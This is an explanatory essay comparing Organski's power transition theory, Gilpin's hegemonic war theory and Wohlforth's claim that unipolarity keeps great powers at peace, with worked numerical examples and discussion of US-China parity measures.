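# Power Transition Theory, Hegemonic War Theory and the Claim That a Unipolar World Is Peaceful

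## Power, parity and two opposite views of what keeps the peace

Power transition theory is meant to explain why the largest wars break out. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set it out in *World Politics* (1958). He held that peace among the strongest states lasts while one of them stands clearly above the others, and that danger comes when a discontented rival catches up. Robert Gilpin came to a similar view in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), and his version is called hegemonic war theory. Both men argued against the much older idea of the balance of power, according to which peace lasts while no state stands above the others.

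The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States without an equal, and William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that such a large lead removes the main cause of war between great powers. China's economy has since grown much faster than the American one. Whether that growth makes war more or less likely depends on which of the two views is right.

### What counts as power

"Power" in this literature can mean either a state's resources or the influence it gets from them. In *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth separate the two because strong states do not always get the outcomes they want. The United States had far more resources of nearly every kind than North Vietnam and still failed in Vietnam. In the debate over parity, power means resources. A theory linking power to war would be circular if scholars measured power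 by who wins wars.

Kugler and Tamen, who helped develop power transition theory, set it out in *Regional Challenge*. They name three components of power: population, economic productivity and political capacity, which is a government's ability to tax, mobilise and direct what its people produce. Population sets the upper limit on power. A country with four times its rival's population matches the rival's total output once it produces a quarter as much per person, which is why Kugler and Tamen expected China to overtake the United States long before it became a rich country. Population changes slowly, while productivity can rise within a decade or two. Political capacity is the most volatile of the three, according to a University of Hawaii summary of the book *Power Transitions* (2000). Kugler and Tamen leave it out of their forecasts because nobody can predict it accurately, which leaves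 population times output per person, or gross domestic product (GDP).

The size of China's economy relative to America's depends heavily on how GDP is measured. In the figures that Ikenberry and colleagues collected for 2009, China's GDP was 32 percent of America's at market exchange rates and about 62 percent after adjusting for lower prices in China. Economists call the adjusted figure "purchasing power parity", which is unrelated to parity of power between states. Chinese defence spending that year was 15 percent of America's.

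The main alternative to GDP is a composite index from the Correlates of War project, a database on states and their wars. It combines total and urban population, military spending and personnel, iron and steel production, and fuel consumption. *The Topography of Geopolitics*, published in The Strategy Bridge, argues against relying on the index because it rewards size and leaves out efficiency. The article points out that, on this index, the Soviet Union passed the United States in the late 1960s and China drew level with it in 2004. Kugler and Tamen had already argued that the index and GDP correlate highly. Even if they do across all states, the two measures can differ by decades on when a challenger catches up with the leading state, which is the comparison of most interest.

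Different measures of power give different dates for parity between China and the United States. One puts it in 2004. Degterev, Ramich and Tsvyk (2021), in *U.S. — China*, find that China overtook the United States in price-adjusted GDP in 2014. Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022), in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, use a measure with several dimensions, and China overtakes the United States before 2060 in 26 of their 29 scenarios, most often in the early 2040s. Any claim that war did or did not follow parity therefore depends on the measure used to date parity.

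### Great powers, poles and unipolarity

A great power is a state with a large enough share of the world's resources to matter in any contest among the strongest. Scholars draw the line in different places. Kugler and Tamen rank the leading state first, followed by a group made up of China, Japan, Russia, the European Union taken as a whole, and potentially India. They place France and Italy one level lower, as middle powers, whose demands others cannot dismiss but who have too few resources to challenge for the lead. Ikenberry and colleagues, by contrast, list France, Britain and Germany individually among the major powers. The choice affects any count of wars between great powers, because including more states can add wars to the total but cannot remove any.

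"Pole" is a stricter term. Ikenberry and colleagues, following Kenneth Waltz, the leading modern theorist of the balance of power, define it as a state that has an especially large share of the resources states can use and excels in every component of strength: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military might and competent institutions. Scholars usually describe the distribution of power, meaning how these resources are divided among states, by counting poles. According to Ikenberry and colleagues, scholars widely accept that the world had four or more poles before 1945 (multipolarity), two by about 1950 (bipolarity) and one by the 1990s.

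In a unipolar system, one state is clearly far more powerful than any other. In 2009, for example, the United States produced 23 percent of world output at market exchange rates and accounted for 43 percent of world military spending, while spending only about 4 percent of its GDP on its military. Between 1950 and 1970, with the Soviet Union as a rival, it had spent nearly 10 percent.

The word "unipolar" describes only resources. Hegemony and empire are political relationships in which one state directs or rules others, and a unipolar system might or might not contain them. Ikenberry and colleagues also caution that the number of poles is at best a necessary part of an explanation of what states do. Scholars now dispute whether the world is still unipolar. Lind (2024) cites, among other works, Brooks and Wohlforth's *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), a defence of American staying power,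 and Tunsjø's *The Return of Bipolarity in World Politics*.

Preponderance is a looser term than unipolarity. It means that no single rival comes near the leading state. A state can be preponderant in total output without leading in every category of strength, so preponderance alone does not make a system unipolar.

### Equality as a deterrent and equality as a danger

Balance-of-power theorists begin from anarchy, meaning only that no world government enforces laws on states. In Williams's account in *The Balance of Power and War*, a state that nobody will rescue has to look after itself, so it builds up its forces. If one state gains a preponderance of power, no other can check it, so it imposes its will, and conflict and war follow. Where power is equal, a would-be attacker cannot count on winning and has good reason to hold back.

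States might arm or ally against whichever state grows too strong without equality producing peace, and equality might produce peace even if states don't behave that way. Ikenberry and colleagues note that the lack of a balancing response to American power after the Cold War puzzled some scholars, while others thought they saw early or indirect forms of balancing. If the puzzled scholars are right, that counts against the claim that states balance, but it doesn't show whether equality would have been safer.

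Organski and Gilpin both saw international politics as a hierarchy. The leading state shapes the rules of trade, security and diplomacy, and it and its allies benefit from them. It has little reason to attack weaker states, which have little hope of defeating it. In its description of *Parity and War*, a collection on this school's work, the University of Michigan Press summarizes the thesis that peace holds when a preponderant nation supports the status quo. Peace is at risk when a state that resents the rules becomes strong enough to contest them.

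Both camps accept that leaders seldom start a war they expect to lose, but they disagree about who has a reason to start one. Balance-of-power theorists see the strong state as the threat because nothing restrains it. Organski's followers think the strong state already has most of what it wants, and that the threat comes from an aggrieved state that has recently gained the means to fight.

The two camps disagree less about changes in power. An article at E-International Relations, a website for students of world politics, quotes a summary of balance-of-power theory according to which changes in the distribution of power are often dangerous. Organski would have agreed, so a war that breaks out while power is shifting quickly does little to decide between the two views. Long periods of stable equality and long periods of stable inequality provide better evidence.

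### Parity, and the wars in question

Parity means rough equality of power. Later power transition work counts a challenger as at parity when it has between 80 and 120 percent of the leading state's resources. Overtaking happens at 100 percent, when the challenger passes the leading state. Degterev and colleagues trace the lower limit to Organski and Kugler's *The War Ledger* (1980), but for the upper limit they offer only a diagram adapted from a 2018 work. Both limits are conventions, and there is little reason to think that leaders reason differently at 79 percent than at 81.

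Power transition theorists disagree about where in the parity band the danger of war peaks. Degterev and colleagues cite *Power Transitions* for a peak at a ratio of 4 to 5 or 5 to 6, when the challenger has 80 to 83 percent of the leading state's power. Kugler and Tamen use a model in which conflict peaks just after the challenger reaches parity. The timing affects which state is likelier to attack. Power transition theorists do not expect challengers to attack before they have at least reached parity because, as the political scientist Rauch puts it, challengers are not suicidal. If wars tend to start earlier, the leading state is the likelier attacker.

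A leading state that attacks because it expects to be weaker later is fighting a preventive war. In a pre-emptive war, by contrast, the attacker believes that the other side is about to strike. Degterev and colleagues allow for preventive war by the leading state within power transition theory. Preventive war fits awkwardly with the claim that a large gap in power is safe, because the best time to fight a growing rival is while it is still weak.

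Kugler and Tamen define great-power war narrowly, as war among top-ranking states that reorders the international system, as the two World Wars did. They treat Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as regional wars because the fighting never spread to the home territory of the powers that sent troops from outside. Korea is harder to classify, because American and Chinese soldiers fought each other there for more than two years, and a researcher who asks only which armies fought may well count it as a great-power war. By Kugler and Tamen's definition, there has been no great-power war since 1945.

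### Two invented states

Suppose state A has 100 units of power and state B has 40. A balance-of-power theorist finds this alarming because A could defeat B without heavy losses, and only A's restraint protects B. On this view, B's leaders should be arming and looking for allies. A power transition theorist expects peace, because B cannot overturn the order that A upholds even if B's leaders dislike it. Kugler and Tammen think a dissatisfied state in this position may be forced to cooperate.

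If B grows until it has 90 units to A's 100, a balance-of-power theorist worries less about war, because neither side could attack with any confidence of winning. For a power transition theorist, B has now entered the band, and the risk of war depends on whether its leaders accept the existing order. If they do, Kugler and Tamen expect B to pass A without war and think closer integration between the two is likely afterwards. If they do not, the conditions for a major war are in place. Even then, war is not certain. Kugler and Tamen expect conflict in about half of all overtakings where the leading state still heads a well-ordered hierarchy, so a single case could neither prove nor refute their view.

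This prediction depends heavily on whether B is satisfied, which is the hardest part to observe. Kugler and Tamen concede that there is little consensus on what makes satisfaction vary. The theory becomes impossible to test if scholars infer that B was satisfied from the fact that B did not fight.

The example also leaves out how fast B grew. If B's power grows by 7 percent a year and A's by 2 percent, B needs about 17 years to go from 40 percent of A's power to 90 percent, and it spends about eight and a half years between 80 and 120 percent. If B grows by 15 percent a year, it crosses that range in less than three and a half years. On a simple reading of power transition theory, the second case is safer because the dangerous period is shorter. But A's leaders would know while B was still at 40 percent that their lead had only a few years left, and they might conclude that they had to act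 at once.

Does parity cause war, or do wars at parity come from grievances that would have led to fighting anyway? Does a large gap in power prevent war, even though the stronger state can attack at little risk and may want to stop a rival's growth early? Does fast growth change either answer, by shortening the time at parity or by giving the leading state a reason to strike before parity arrives?

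## What Organski and Gilpin argued

Organski and Gilpin both expected peace while one state is far more powerful than the rest, but they explained the end of such a lead differently. Organski's encyclopedia article *Power Transition*, which restates the theory of *World Politics*, traces shifts of power to the spread of industry to different countries at different times and speeds. Gilpin looked at a much longer stretch of history and settled on a more general cause, the uneven growth of power among states. *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) credits this idea to Thucydides, the historian of the fifth-century BC war between Athens and Sparta.

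### Organski's three stages of growth

Organski argues that if the whole world had industrialised at the same time and speed, international relations would have changed a great deal, but the ranking of nations need not have changed. Instead, industrialisation began in England about two centuries before he wrote, spread slowly through the West, and had only recently reached eastern Europe and Asia. Each country that industrialised gained power in a spurt. Organski compares these countries to runners in a race who take turns to sprint.

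Organski divides a country's growth into three stages for convenience, though he regards the process as continuous. In the stage of potential power, most people live by subsistence farming, capital and technical skill are scarce, and an inefficient government asks little of ordinary people except taxes. Such a country has little power compared with any industrial one, however large its population. A large population still gives it some influence, because other governments can foresee how powerful it would be if it industrialized. He thought India already received some deference because of the power it might have later.

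In the stage of transitional growth, a country moves from farming to industry. Productivity rises, and modern conditions cut the death rate, so the population usually grows quickly. The central government builds a larger and more efficient bureaucracy and tightens its control. Ordinary people take more part in public affairs, and nationalism is often strong. Because several sources of power increase together, a country in this stage can gain power much faster than its income per person would suggest. Organski placed the Soviet Union near the end of this stage.

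A country reaches power maturity once it is highly industrial, as the United States and western Europe were when Organski wrote. It keeps growing, but more slowly, and loses ground to countries still in transition. Organski admitted that his evidence for the slowdown came only from the West, and he presumed that the Soviet Union and eventually China would slow down too. He also allowed that automation might give mature countries a further burst of power and prolong their lead, although he thought automation would eventually destroy the nation-state.

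The disturbance that a rising country causes depends on its size and on how fast it industrialises. Size matters because rapid growth eventually ends. Suppose that late developers slow down as they approach the leading state's output per person and never exceed it. A country with half the leading state's population ends up with half its output and never becomes a challenger. A country with the same population catches up only at the very end of its rapid growth. One with four times the population passes the leading state much earlier, while still growing fast.

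A simple equation shows how population then affects the time a country spends near parity. Organski gave no such equation, but it fits his description. Let *x* be the late developer's output per person as a share of the leading state's, and let it change by

d*x*/d*t* = 0.06*x*(1 − *x*)

each year. A country far behind gains almost 6 percent a year on the leading state, and one that has nearly caught up gains almost nothing. With four times the leading state's population, the late developer goes from 80 to 120 percent of its total output as *x* rises from 0.2 to 0.3, which takes about nine years. With an equal population, it enters that band when *x* reaches 0.8 and never leaves it. If parity itself is the danger, a rival of similar size is a longer-lasting danger than a giant.

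Organski defines power as the ability to influence what other nations do, the broader of the two senses in use. But his stages describe growth in resources. He assumes that influence follows from resources, except in cases like India, where influence comes early.

### The pyramid and the dissatisfied state

In *World Politics*, Organski pictured the nations of the world as a pyramid. The leading state stands alone at the top, with a few great powers below it, then the middle powers, then the many small powers. Colonies and other dependencies, still numerous in 1958, make up the base. The higher a state stands, the more it usually benefits from the arrangements that the leading state upholds.

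Organski calls those arrangements an international order. An order has recognised leaders, a recognised distribution of power and wealth, and recognised rules of trade, diplomacy and war. Organski saw a single order, led by England, during most of the nineteenth century, and two or more competing orders in his own time, the strongest led by the United States. A challenge can therefore come from inside the leading state's order or from the leader of a rival one. The United States took over from England inside the same order, whereas Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union led rival orders.

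Organski uses "dissatisfaction" to mean a state's complaint about its place in the international order. The complaint arises largely from when the state industrialised. The first countries to industrialise wrote the rules and divided the benefits among themselves, so a country that grows strong later has a place that was set when it was weak. It asks for more, but the established powers have little wish to give up what they hold. According to Organski, past challengers turned to war after peaceful bids for a larger share had failed.

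Organski thought the danger came from states that are both powerful and dissatisfied, and there are few of these at any time. A strong state that does well under the existing rules has the means to overturn the order but little reason to. Organski could therefore predict that some overtakings would pass peacefully without weakening his claim that others were dangerous.

As the gap closes, the challenger's leaders expect to rival or surpass the leading state, and they see less and less reason to accept rules they had no part in making. Kugler and Organski's 1989 chapter *The Power Transition*, a review of the theory, describes the leading state's fear that the challenger will pass it, refuse a subordinate place and rewrite the rules. A leading state that expects a challenge will be slower to make concessions, and its reluctance confirms the challenger's belief that asking will get it nothing.

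Organski did not think these fears always end in war. In *World Politics* he names several things that affect the outcome, including how large the challenger's potential power is, how fast it rises, how flexibly the leading state adjusts, and how friendly the two countries are. He thought a fast rise was more dangerous than a slow one, even though it shortens the time at parity, because it leaves both sides unprepared for the change.

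Organski also argues in his article that, over the previous hundred years, challengers started the major wars as they approached equal power but before they reached it. Many later power transition theorists dropped this claim. The timing is odd because a state whose share of power is growing can wait and fight on better terms, or get what it wants without fighting. Kugler and Tammen, discussed in the previous section, put the peak of danger just after parity, which removes the oddity.

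Some of the disagreement may come from whether allies are counted. Organski compares the challenger and its allies with the leading state and its supporters, while the 80-to-120 band compares two single states. If a challenger has 95 units of power and its allies have 15, while the leading state has 100 and its allies have 60, the challenger is at parity with the leading state, but its side has only 69 percent of the other side's power. A war at that point would come at parity if only the two states are compared, and well before parity if allies are included. The two claims about timing therefore need not contradict each other, though this would not make the attack any wiser.

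### What Organski rejected in realism

Realism explains world politics by the competition for power among states that have no government above them. Its main account of how peace lasts was the balance of power, and Organski's first objection was to its view of where power comes from. In the older theory, a king became stronger through diplomacy, alliances and conquest, and his rivals could offset each gain by the same methods. Organski thought this might fit the "dynastic" age before 1750, when many states had roughly equal power and kings could change sides freely. But an industrialising country multiplies its power at home, without taking land or signing treaties.

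Other states cannot easily cancel such growth by rearranging their alliances. They are also less free to rearrange them than kings once were, because they depend economically and militarily on an international order, and leaving it would mean upheaval at home as well as abroad. There are also few states of similar strength left to combine. Organski found that in the two centuries before he wrote, there was usually one leading nation with a vast preponderance of power, and at most two that were nearly equal.

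Kugler and Organski widened the disagreement with realists in their 1989 review. They start from hierarchy, rather than from anarchy as realists do. They think that states compete much as groups do inside a country, under rules shaped by the strongest. They also deny that states seek as much power as possible. In their view, states want the net gains that conflict or cooperation can bring, so a state that gains from the existing order will leave it alone even after becoming strong enough to overturn it. The idea of a satisfied great power would make little sense without that assumption.

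Organski's main historical evidence against the balance of power is the Pax Britannica, the century from 1815 to 1914 when Britain led and no war on the scale of Napoleon's broke out. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because great powers still fought one another in the Crimea in the 1850s and when Prussia defeated Austria and then France. His claim holds only for the very largest wars. The cause of the peace is also open to dispute. Gilpin describes the settlement of 1815 as combining British dominance at sea and in trade with an equilibrium among the states of continental Europe that lasted until Germany united. A defender of the balance of power could credit the peace to that equilibrium rather than to Britain's lead.

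Organski also limited his theory to the period from about 1750, when industrialisation began, to perhaps 2050, by which time he guessed that the whole world would have industrialised. After that, no country would be left to make the rapid gains in power that come with industrialising.

### Gilpin's five propositions

In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin (1981) takes much of his method from economics. He assumes that governments in every period of history weigh the costs and benefits of their actions, although their goals differ from one society to another. He takes from sociology the idea that a system constrains its members. Buyers and sellers create a market through their choices, but none of them can set the price. Similarly, states make up the international system, but none of them fully controls it.

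He builds the theory from five propositions, of which the first two appear at the head of the chapter *Stability and Change*:

1. An international system is stable, or in equilibrium, if "no state believes it profitable to attempt to change the system".
2. A state will try to change the system if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs.
3. It will go on expanding its territory, political influence and economic reach until a further step would cost at least as much as it brings in.
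4. Once a state has reached that limit, the cost of keeping its position tends to rise faster than its economic capacity to pay.
5. If states do not resolve the resulting imbalance, the system will change, and a new equilibrium will reflect the new distribution of power.

A system can be in equilibrium in this sense even if no state is content with it. Suppose a state would gain 60 from rewriting the rules, and the attempt would cost 30 whether or not it succeeded. With a 20 percent chance of success, the expected benefit is 12, which is less than the cost, so the state leaves the rules alone. If growth raises that chance to 60 percent, the expected benefit is 36, which is more than the cost, and the state has a reason to act even though its opinion of the rules has not changed. Gilpin thinks that as a state gains power, the benefits of change increase and the cost decreases.

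Gilpin names three elements of an international system that can fall out of step with power: the hierarchy of prestige, the division of territory, and the international economy. By prestige he means roughly a state's reputation for strength, which lets it get its way without fighting. A state that won the last great war may keep the influence, land and trading rules that suited its strength at the time, long after another state has become as strong. Gilpin calls this mismatch between privileges and strength disequilibrium, and in his view a hegemonic war resolves it.

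Gilpin's propositions are looser than their form suggests. He called them generalisations from historical experience and said he had not tested them against the evidence. He thought scholars could turn many of them into testable hypotheses, but that this would take another book. He accepted that he had to choose between explaining trivial matters exactly and important matters imprecisely, and he chose the latter. His propositions therefore do not commit him to a date or a threshold, and a war that broke out in some other way would not refute them.

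### The rising cost of leadership

Gilpin's fourth proposition explains why no lead lasts. He divides a nation's income into protection, consumption and investment, and argues that the first two tend to crowd out the third. A leading state pays for forces that protect its allies and trade routes as well as its own territory. Its allies have little reason to pay their full share, because they are protected anyway. Other countries copy the technology and organisation that gave the leading state its lead, so it has to spend more to stay ahead. At home, people grow used to a high standard of living and are reluctant to give any of it up.

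A leading state can come under strain without making a mistake or suffering a defeat if the cost of its commitments grows slightly faster than its output. If it spends 5 percent of its output on commitments, and output grows by 2 percent a year while their cost grows by 4 percent, they take up 10 percent of output after about 36 years. If the government covers the rising cost by cutting investment, output growth falls below 2 percent and the share doubles sooner.

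A government in this position can look for more resources by raising taxes, demanding payments from the countries it protects, or using what it already has more efficiently. Higher taxes meet resistance and may reduce the investment on which future strength depends. Using resources better would avoid both problems, but it usually requires reforms that powerful groups at home oppose.

The state's other option is to reduce its commitments by giving up distant positions, sharing the burden with friendlier powers, or making concessions to the challenger. Britain did some of this before 1914. But when a state retreats, its allies may conclude that they can no longer rely on its protection, and the challenger may take a concession as a sign of weakness and ask for another. Since prestige allows a leading state to get its way with little use of force, a badly handled retreat can make its remaining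 commitments harder to maintain.

The third option is preventive war. If the leading state wins, it no longer has to bear the rising cost of keeping up with its rival. Gilpin thought this was the most attractive answer to decline and that leaders who saw only a choice between decline and war had generally fought. This strong claim rests on his reading of history, not on a count of cases in which declining states chose otherwise. It also depends on leaders seeing no other way out. The less a state must sacrifice under the other two options, the weaker the case for attacking.

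### From hierarchy to hegemonic war

Gilpin took his account of how such wars come about from Thucydides. He argues that Thucydides recognized that the Greek cities formed a system, that the distribution of power among the strongest of them held it together, and that uneven growth would break it up. Thucydides famously attributed the Peloponnesian War to "the growth of the power of Athens" and the alarm this caused in Sparta. Gilpin also adopted Thucydides' view that people act from interest, pride and above all fear, and that greater knowledge or wealth does not change this.

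Thucydides modelled his explanation on medicine. Doctors of the school of Hippocrates explained an illness by observing its symptoms and charting its course through crisis to recovery or death, and Gilpin reads the *History* as the same kind of record. In his account, the system is stable at first, with a clear ranking and one state at the head. A lower-ranked state then grows disproportionately and comes into conflict with the leader. Both gather allies until the system has split into two blocs, and from then on one side's gain is the other's loss. At that point a small event can set off a crisis and then a major war, and the outcome decides which state leads next.

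Sparta was the leading city of Greece when land armies and farming were the basis of power. Several changes then favoured Athens. Its poor soil had kept invaders away, and refugees had come from the rest of Greece. Its population outgrew its land, so the city turned to trade and colonies. Ships and money became more important in war, and city walls reduced the value of Sparta's army. After the Persian wars, Athens acquired an empire while Sparta withdrew into isolation. Athens had overthrown its landed aristocracy, and a commercial elite with an interest in expansion had taken over.

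The Spartans could not copy Athens, because their economy depended on enslaved people, the helots, and their greatest fear was a helot revolt. Adopting the Athenian way of making money and fighting wars would have changed the society that their foreign policy existed to protect. The quarrel over the neighbouring city of Megara threatened to give Athens a way into the Peloponnese, where it could have helped the helots to rebel. The Spartans sent an ultimatum, and war followed.

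According to Gilpin, the critical moment came when the Spartans began to believe that time was on the side of Athens. After that, they were deciding only when to fight. He notes that some historians think Athenian power had already peaked, but replies that the Spartans acted on what they believed. This reply fairly explains Sparta's motives, but it creates a problem for the wider theory. If a false belief about growth can start a war, an observer cannot tell when the danger is greatest by measuring the actual distribution of power.

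In a hegemonic war, nearly every state in the system takes part, the fighting decides who will lead and on what terms, and the participants accept few limits on how they fight. Gilpin argues that most wars instead come from escalation, in which governments react to one another's moves until they are at war, and have nothing to do with the ranking of states. A hegemonic war may also begin over something minor, but it becomes a different kind of war because the ranking no longer matched states' power when it began.

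Gilpin counts three hegemonic wars in modern times: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War, with the Second as its continuation. Each came after a change in the sources of power. Mobile artillery, professional infantry and the bureaucratic state developed around the time of the first. The French Revolution produced mass armies and a new kind of nationalism, and before 1914 industry had spread from Britain to the continent. The Thirty Years' War fits the pattern least well, because it is hard to pick out a leading state in decline and a single rival catching up with it. Gilpin describes a Habsburg bid for control of Europe and a struggle over religion and the form of the state, in which Sweden, France, Spain and others fought at different times.

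### Where the two theories differ

For Organski, the leading state loses its position because other countries industrialize after it has. It may govern itself well and spend little on its allies, and still fall behind a country with four times as many people. Gilpin agrees that rivals grow at different rates, but he adds that leadership weakens the leading state. Once the whole world is industrial, Organski's mechanism stops working, whereas Gilpin would expect some new source of wealth or military strength to favour one state over another, as ships and money favoured Athens. Gilpin lists Organski's theory among the elaborations of Thucydides. Organski could hardly have accepted that description, since he thought his theory did not apply before 1750.

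Neither man expected states to rise and fall on a fixed schedule. Gilpin's stages follow an order, but the time from one to the next can be a generation or several centuries. Other scholars who followed Organski did look for regularity. According to the political scientist Joshua Goldstein, whose survey of this literature appears in P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies*, Charles Doran and Wes Parsons (1980) assumed a "power cycle" and fitted regular curves to the relative capabilities of nine great powers.

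Organski argues that the challenger attacks. Gilpin declines to say in general who attacks, because historians often cannot agree on who started a particular war. Most historians blame the Athenian decree against Megara for the Peloponnesian War, but he thinks one can as easily call the decree the first act of a war that Sparta and its allies had already begun. In his own narrative and his treatment of preventive war, however, the declining state brings on the war.

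Both men thus describe wars that start before the challenger overtakes the dominant state, but Organski's attacker is the challenger and Gilpin's is the declining state. The declining state's motive is easier to understand, since it expects to lose its advantage. A challenger that attacks early gives up an advantage it expects to gain, which Organski has to explain by anger at the existing order, help from allies, or miscalculation. Gilpin also observes that on the eve of the Peloponnesian War, and again in 1914, each side believed it had to fight while it still had the advantage. Relative power cannot decline for both rivals at once, so at least one of them had misread the trend or was thinking of something other than the overall balance, such as a temporary lead in armaments.

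Organski treats dissatisfaction as a separate condition, which arises from the way earlier industrialisers divided the benefits. Gilpin includes it in the benefits that a state expects from changing the system, so a large enough chance of success can make up for a mild grievance. The two would therefore explain a peaceful overtaking differently. Organski would say that the rising state accepted the order, as he thought the United States had done under British leadership. Gilpin's propositions imply that the rising state expected to gain too little from a challenge to make it worthwhile, perhaps because the leading state had already given it most of what it wanted.

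This affects what a leading state could do to avoid war. If Organski is right, it can give a rising state a larger share early and turn a future challenger into a supporter. Gilpin's logic also allows for concessions, because they reduce what the rising state would gain by fighting. But concessions also reduce the leading state's prestige, and they may strengthen a rival that will want more later. Goldstein, in P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, says Organski's approach gives conservative policy advice, because it implies that protecting the status quo is the best guarantee of peace and that Americans should resist any erosion of their lead. The advice is less one-sided if dissatisfaction gets the weight Organski gave it, since a state can also protect the status quo by making it worth more to others.

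Neither theory makes war inevitable, although Gilpin's language sometimes suggests it. He writes of an inevitable course and an inevitable crisis when he summarises Thucydides. In the same article, he calls the structure of the system a necessary but not sufficient cause of hegemonic war and admits his theory cannot forecast who will start one, when, or with what result. He compares it to the theory of evolution, which he thinks helps explain what has happened without making testable predictions. He thought nuclear weapons made leaders more anxious to avoid such a war but did not make it impossible.

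Organski was careful too. Kim and Gates (2015) point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that he foresaw China's rise in 1958 but was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States. Even so, his theory is easier to test than Gilpin's. He argued that major war requires both parity and a dissatisfied challenger, so a major war between satisfied powers, or one started by a challenger far below parity, would count against the theory.

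Organski and Gilpin also differ on how long a peaceful gap in power can last. Organski expects the leading state's preponderance to hold until some large country industrialises. Under Gilpin's fourth proposition, the leading state's own burdens would narrow the gap even if no country as large as China were about to industrialise.

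## From dangerous parity to a peaceful gap: the unipolar inference

Organski and Gilpin wrote mainly about how a leading state loses its lead. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth considered the opposite situation. He argued that the United States had a lead so large that no rival could close it for a long time, and that this lead made war between great powers less likely.

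The gap had widened during the 1990s. Brooks and Wohlforth note in *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002) that Russia's decline sped up after the Soviet collapse and that Japan stagnated. Ikenberry reports in the introduction to *America Unrivaled* (2002) that the American economy grew by 27 percent between 1990 and 1998, the European Union's by 15 percent and Japan's by 9 percent. Even so, most scholars expected the American lead to be brief. The columnist Charles Krauthammer had called it a "unipolar moment", and Kenneth Waltz thought other great powers would soon restore a balance.

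Wohlforth uses "stability" to claim both that unipolarity lasts and that it is peaceful. Monteiro points out in *Unrest Assured* that Waltz had used the word in both senses in 1964 and later called this a mistake. A system can have either property without the other, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### The argument in steps

Wohlforth's central passage, which Monteiro quotes at length, does not mention the 80-to-120 band of the power transition scholars. It concerns what a rival could hope to achieve. In Wohlforth's view, no other major power could follow a policy that required it to defeat the United States in a war or outlast it in a long rivalry. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

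1. States fight over leadership of the system only when a challenger has some prospect of prevailing against the leading state.
2. A challenger has such a prospect only if its power, alone or with allies, comes near the leading state's.
3. In a unipolar system, no other state comes near the leading state, and no alliance strong enough to match it is likely to form.
4. So a unipolar system contains no war over leadership.
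5. Rivalry over leadership was a main cause of war between great powers in earlier systems.
6. So unipolarity removes a main cause of great-power war.

The first four steps form a strict deduction, but the last is weaker because great powers can fight for other reasons. Wohlforth accordingly wrote in 1999 that unipolarity "favors the absence of war among the great powers" but does not end all conflict. Wohlforth (2012), replying to Monteiro, stressed that the claim is relative, since earlier systems all had rivalry for the top place and alliances against the strongest state, and a unipolar system has neither.

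Wohlforth thought that power transition theorists and their balance-of-power opponents should both accept that a unipolar world is peaceful. Organski's followers expect war when a challenger catches up with the leading state, and a unipolar world has no such challenger. Balance-of-power theorists trace many wars to competition for allies and uncertainty about who will side with whom, but states have no reason to compete for allies when no alliance could match the strongest state. Balance-of-power theorists could still object that a state nobody can match is the most dangerous kind.

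### What else a clear gap might do

Wohlforth also expected a clear gap to prevent wars that begin by mistake. Suppose each side overrates its own strength by 10 percent and underrates its rival's by the same amount. If their true strengths are 100 and 95, both will believe they are ahead. If they are 100 and 30, the weaker side will estimate 33 against 90 and still know that it would lose. But a clear gap only prevents mistakes about who would win an all-out war. A weak state can judge the balance correctly and still wrongly bet that the leading state will not think the quarrel worth fighting over.

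He also expected less rivalry among the states just below the top. The leading state has the means and the motive to maintain alliances and security institutions that calm local conflicts, and the other states do better by siding with it than by spending on a hopeless effort to match it. In a chapter of Ikenberry's volume, Charles Kupchan similarly argues that American forces in East Asia hold regional rivalries in check. If they left, he writes, Japan and Korea would probably build up their own forces, at the risk of an arms race. But he adds that the American forces also alienate China.

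This calming effect depends on what the leading state does with its strength, because a state with the same lead could bring its forces home. Wohlforth accepted this point from Monteiro, writing in 2012 that unipolarity explains why rivalry for the top place is unlikely but does not fully explain why other major powers so seldom fight one another. The full explanation also includes the leading state's decision to provide security in the most important regions. In 1999 he had already named American withdrawal as the chief threat to the system. The Cato Institute's chapter *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* disputes the value of staying. It argues that American alliances are likely to fail where war is most probable and are unnecessary almost everywhere else, and that no single state is likely to dominate Eurasia whatever Washington does.

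Wohlforth gave a different reason for expecting peace in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009). Drawing on psychology and sociology, he argued that leaders want their country to rank high for its own sake, as people do within a group. When several states have similar strength, their ranking is unclear. One may have the largest navy and another the largest army, so both can claim the higher rank. This leads to dissatisfaction and clashes over the existing order. When states are more unequal, their ranking is clearer and they have less to dispute. A return to two or more poles would therefore make war more likely, even between great powers with little material reason to fight.

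Wohlforth's argument links parity and dissatisfaction, which Organski kept separate. If he is right about status, approaching parity can itself make a contented state dissatisfied, so its good relations with the leading state at 50 percent of that state's power don't reliably predict its behaviour at 90 percent. But a single clear leader settles only who is first, and China, Russia, Japan and India could still dispute the places below. The argument also concerns what makes conflict more or less likely, so it cannot show that war under unipolarity is impossible. According to the summary of its 2012 reprint, many scholars doubt that unipolarity caused the low level of military competition among major powers that has accompanied it.

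### Parity as a necessary condition

Power transition theorists usually say that parity makes war more likely. The deduction from a large gap to the absence of war over leadership requires a stronger claim, that such wars never happen without near parity. Write W for a war over leadership and P for near parity. If P is necessary for W, then

Pr(W | not P) = 0,

and a large gap rules the war out. If parity only raises the risk, then

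Pr(W | P) > Pr(W | not P) > 0,

and a large gap makes the war less likely without preventing it.

A small annual risk of war adds up over a long period. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a war over leadership is 2 percent a year at parity and 0.4 percent a year under a large gap. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one war is about 45 percent at parity and 11 percent under the gap. Over a century, the chance under the gap is 33 percent, higher than the 26 percent for fifteen years at parity. On these numbers, a long period of preponderance is safer per year than a quick overtaking but more dangerous in total.

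Much of the evidence that scholars cite about parity has no bearing on the strict version of the inference, which holds that a war over leadership requires parity. Kugler and Tammen expect conflict in only about half of overtakings, and the United States overtook Britain without a war. Both points show that parity is not sufficient for war, but Wohlforth never needed to claim that it was. A war over leadership that began across a wide power gap would refute him.

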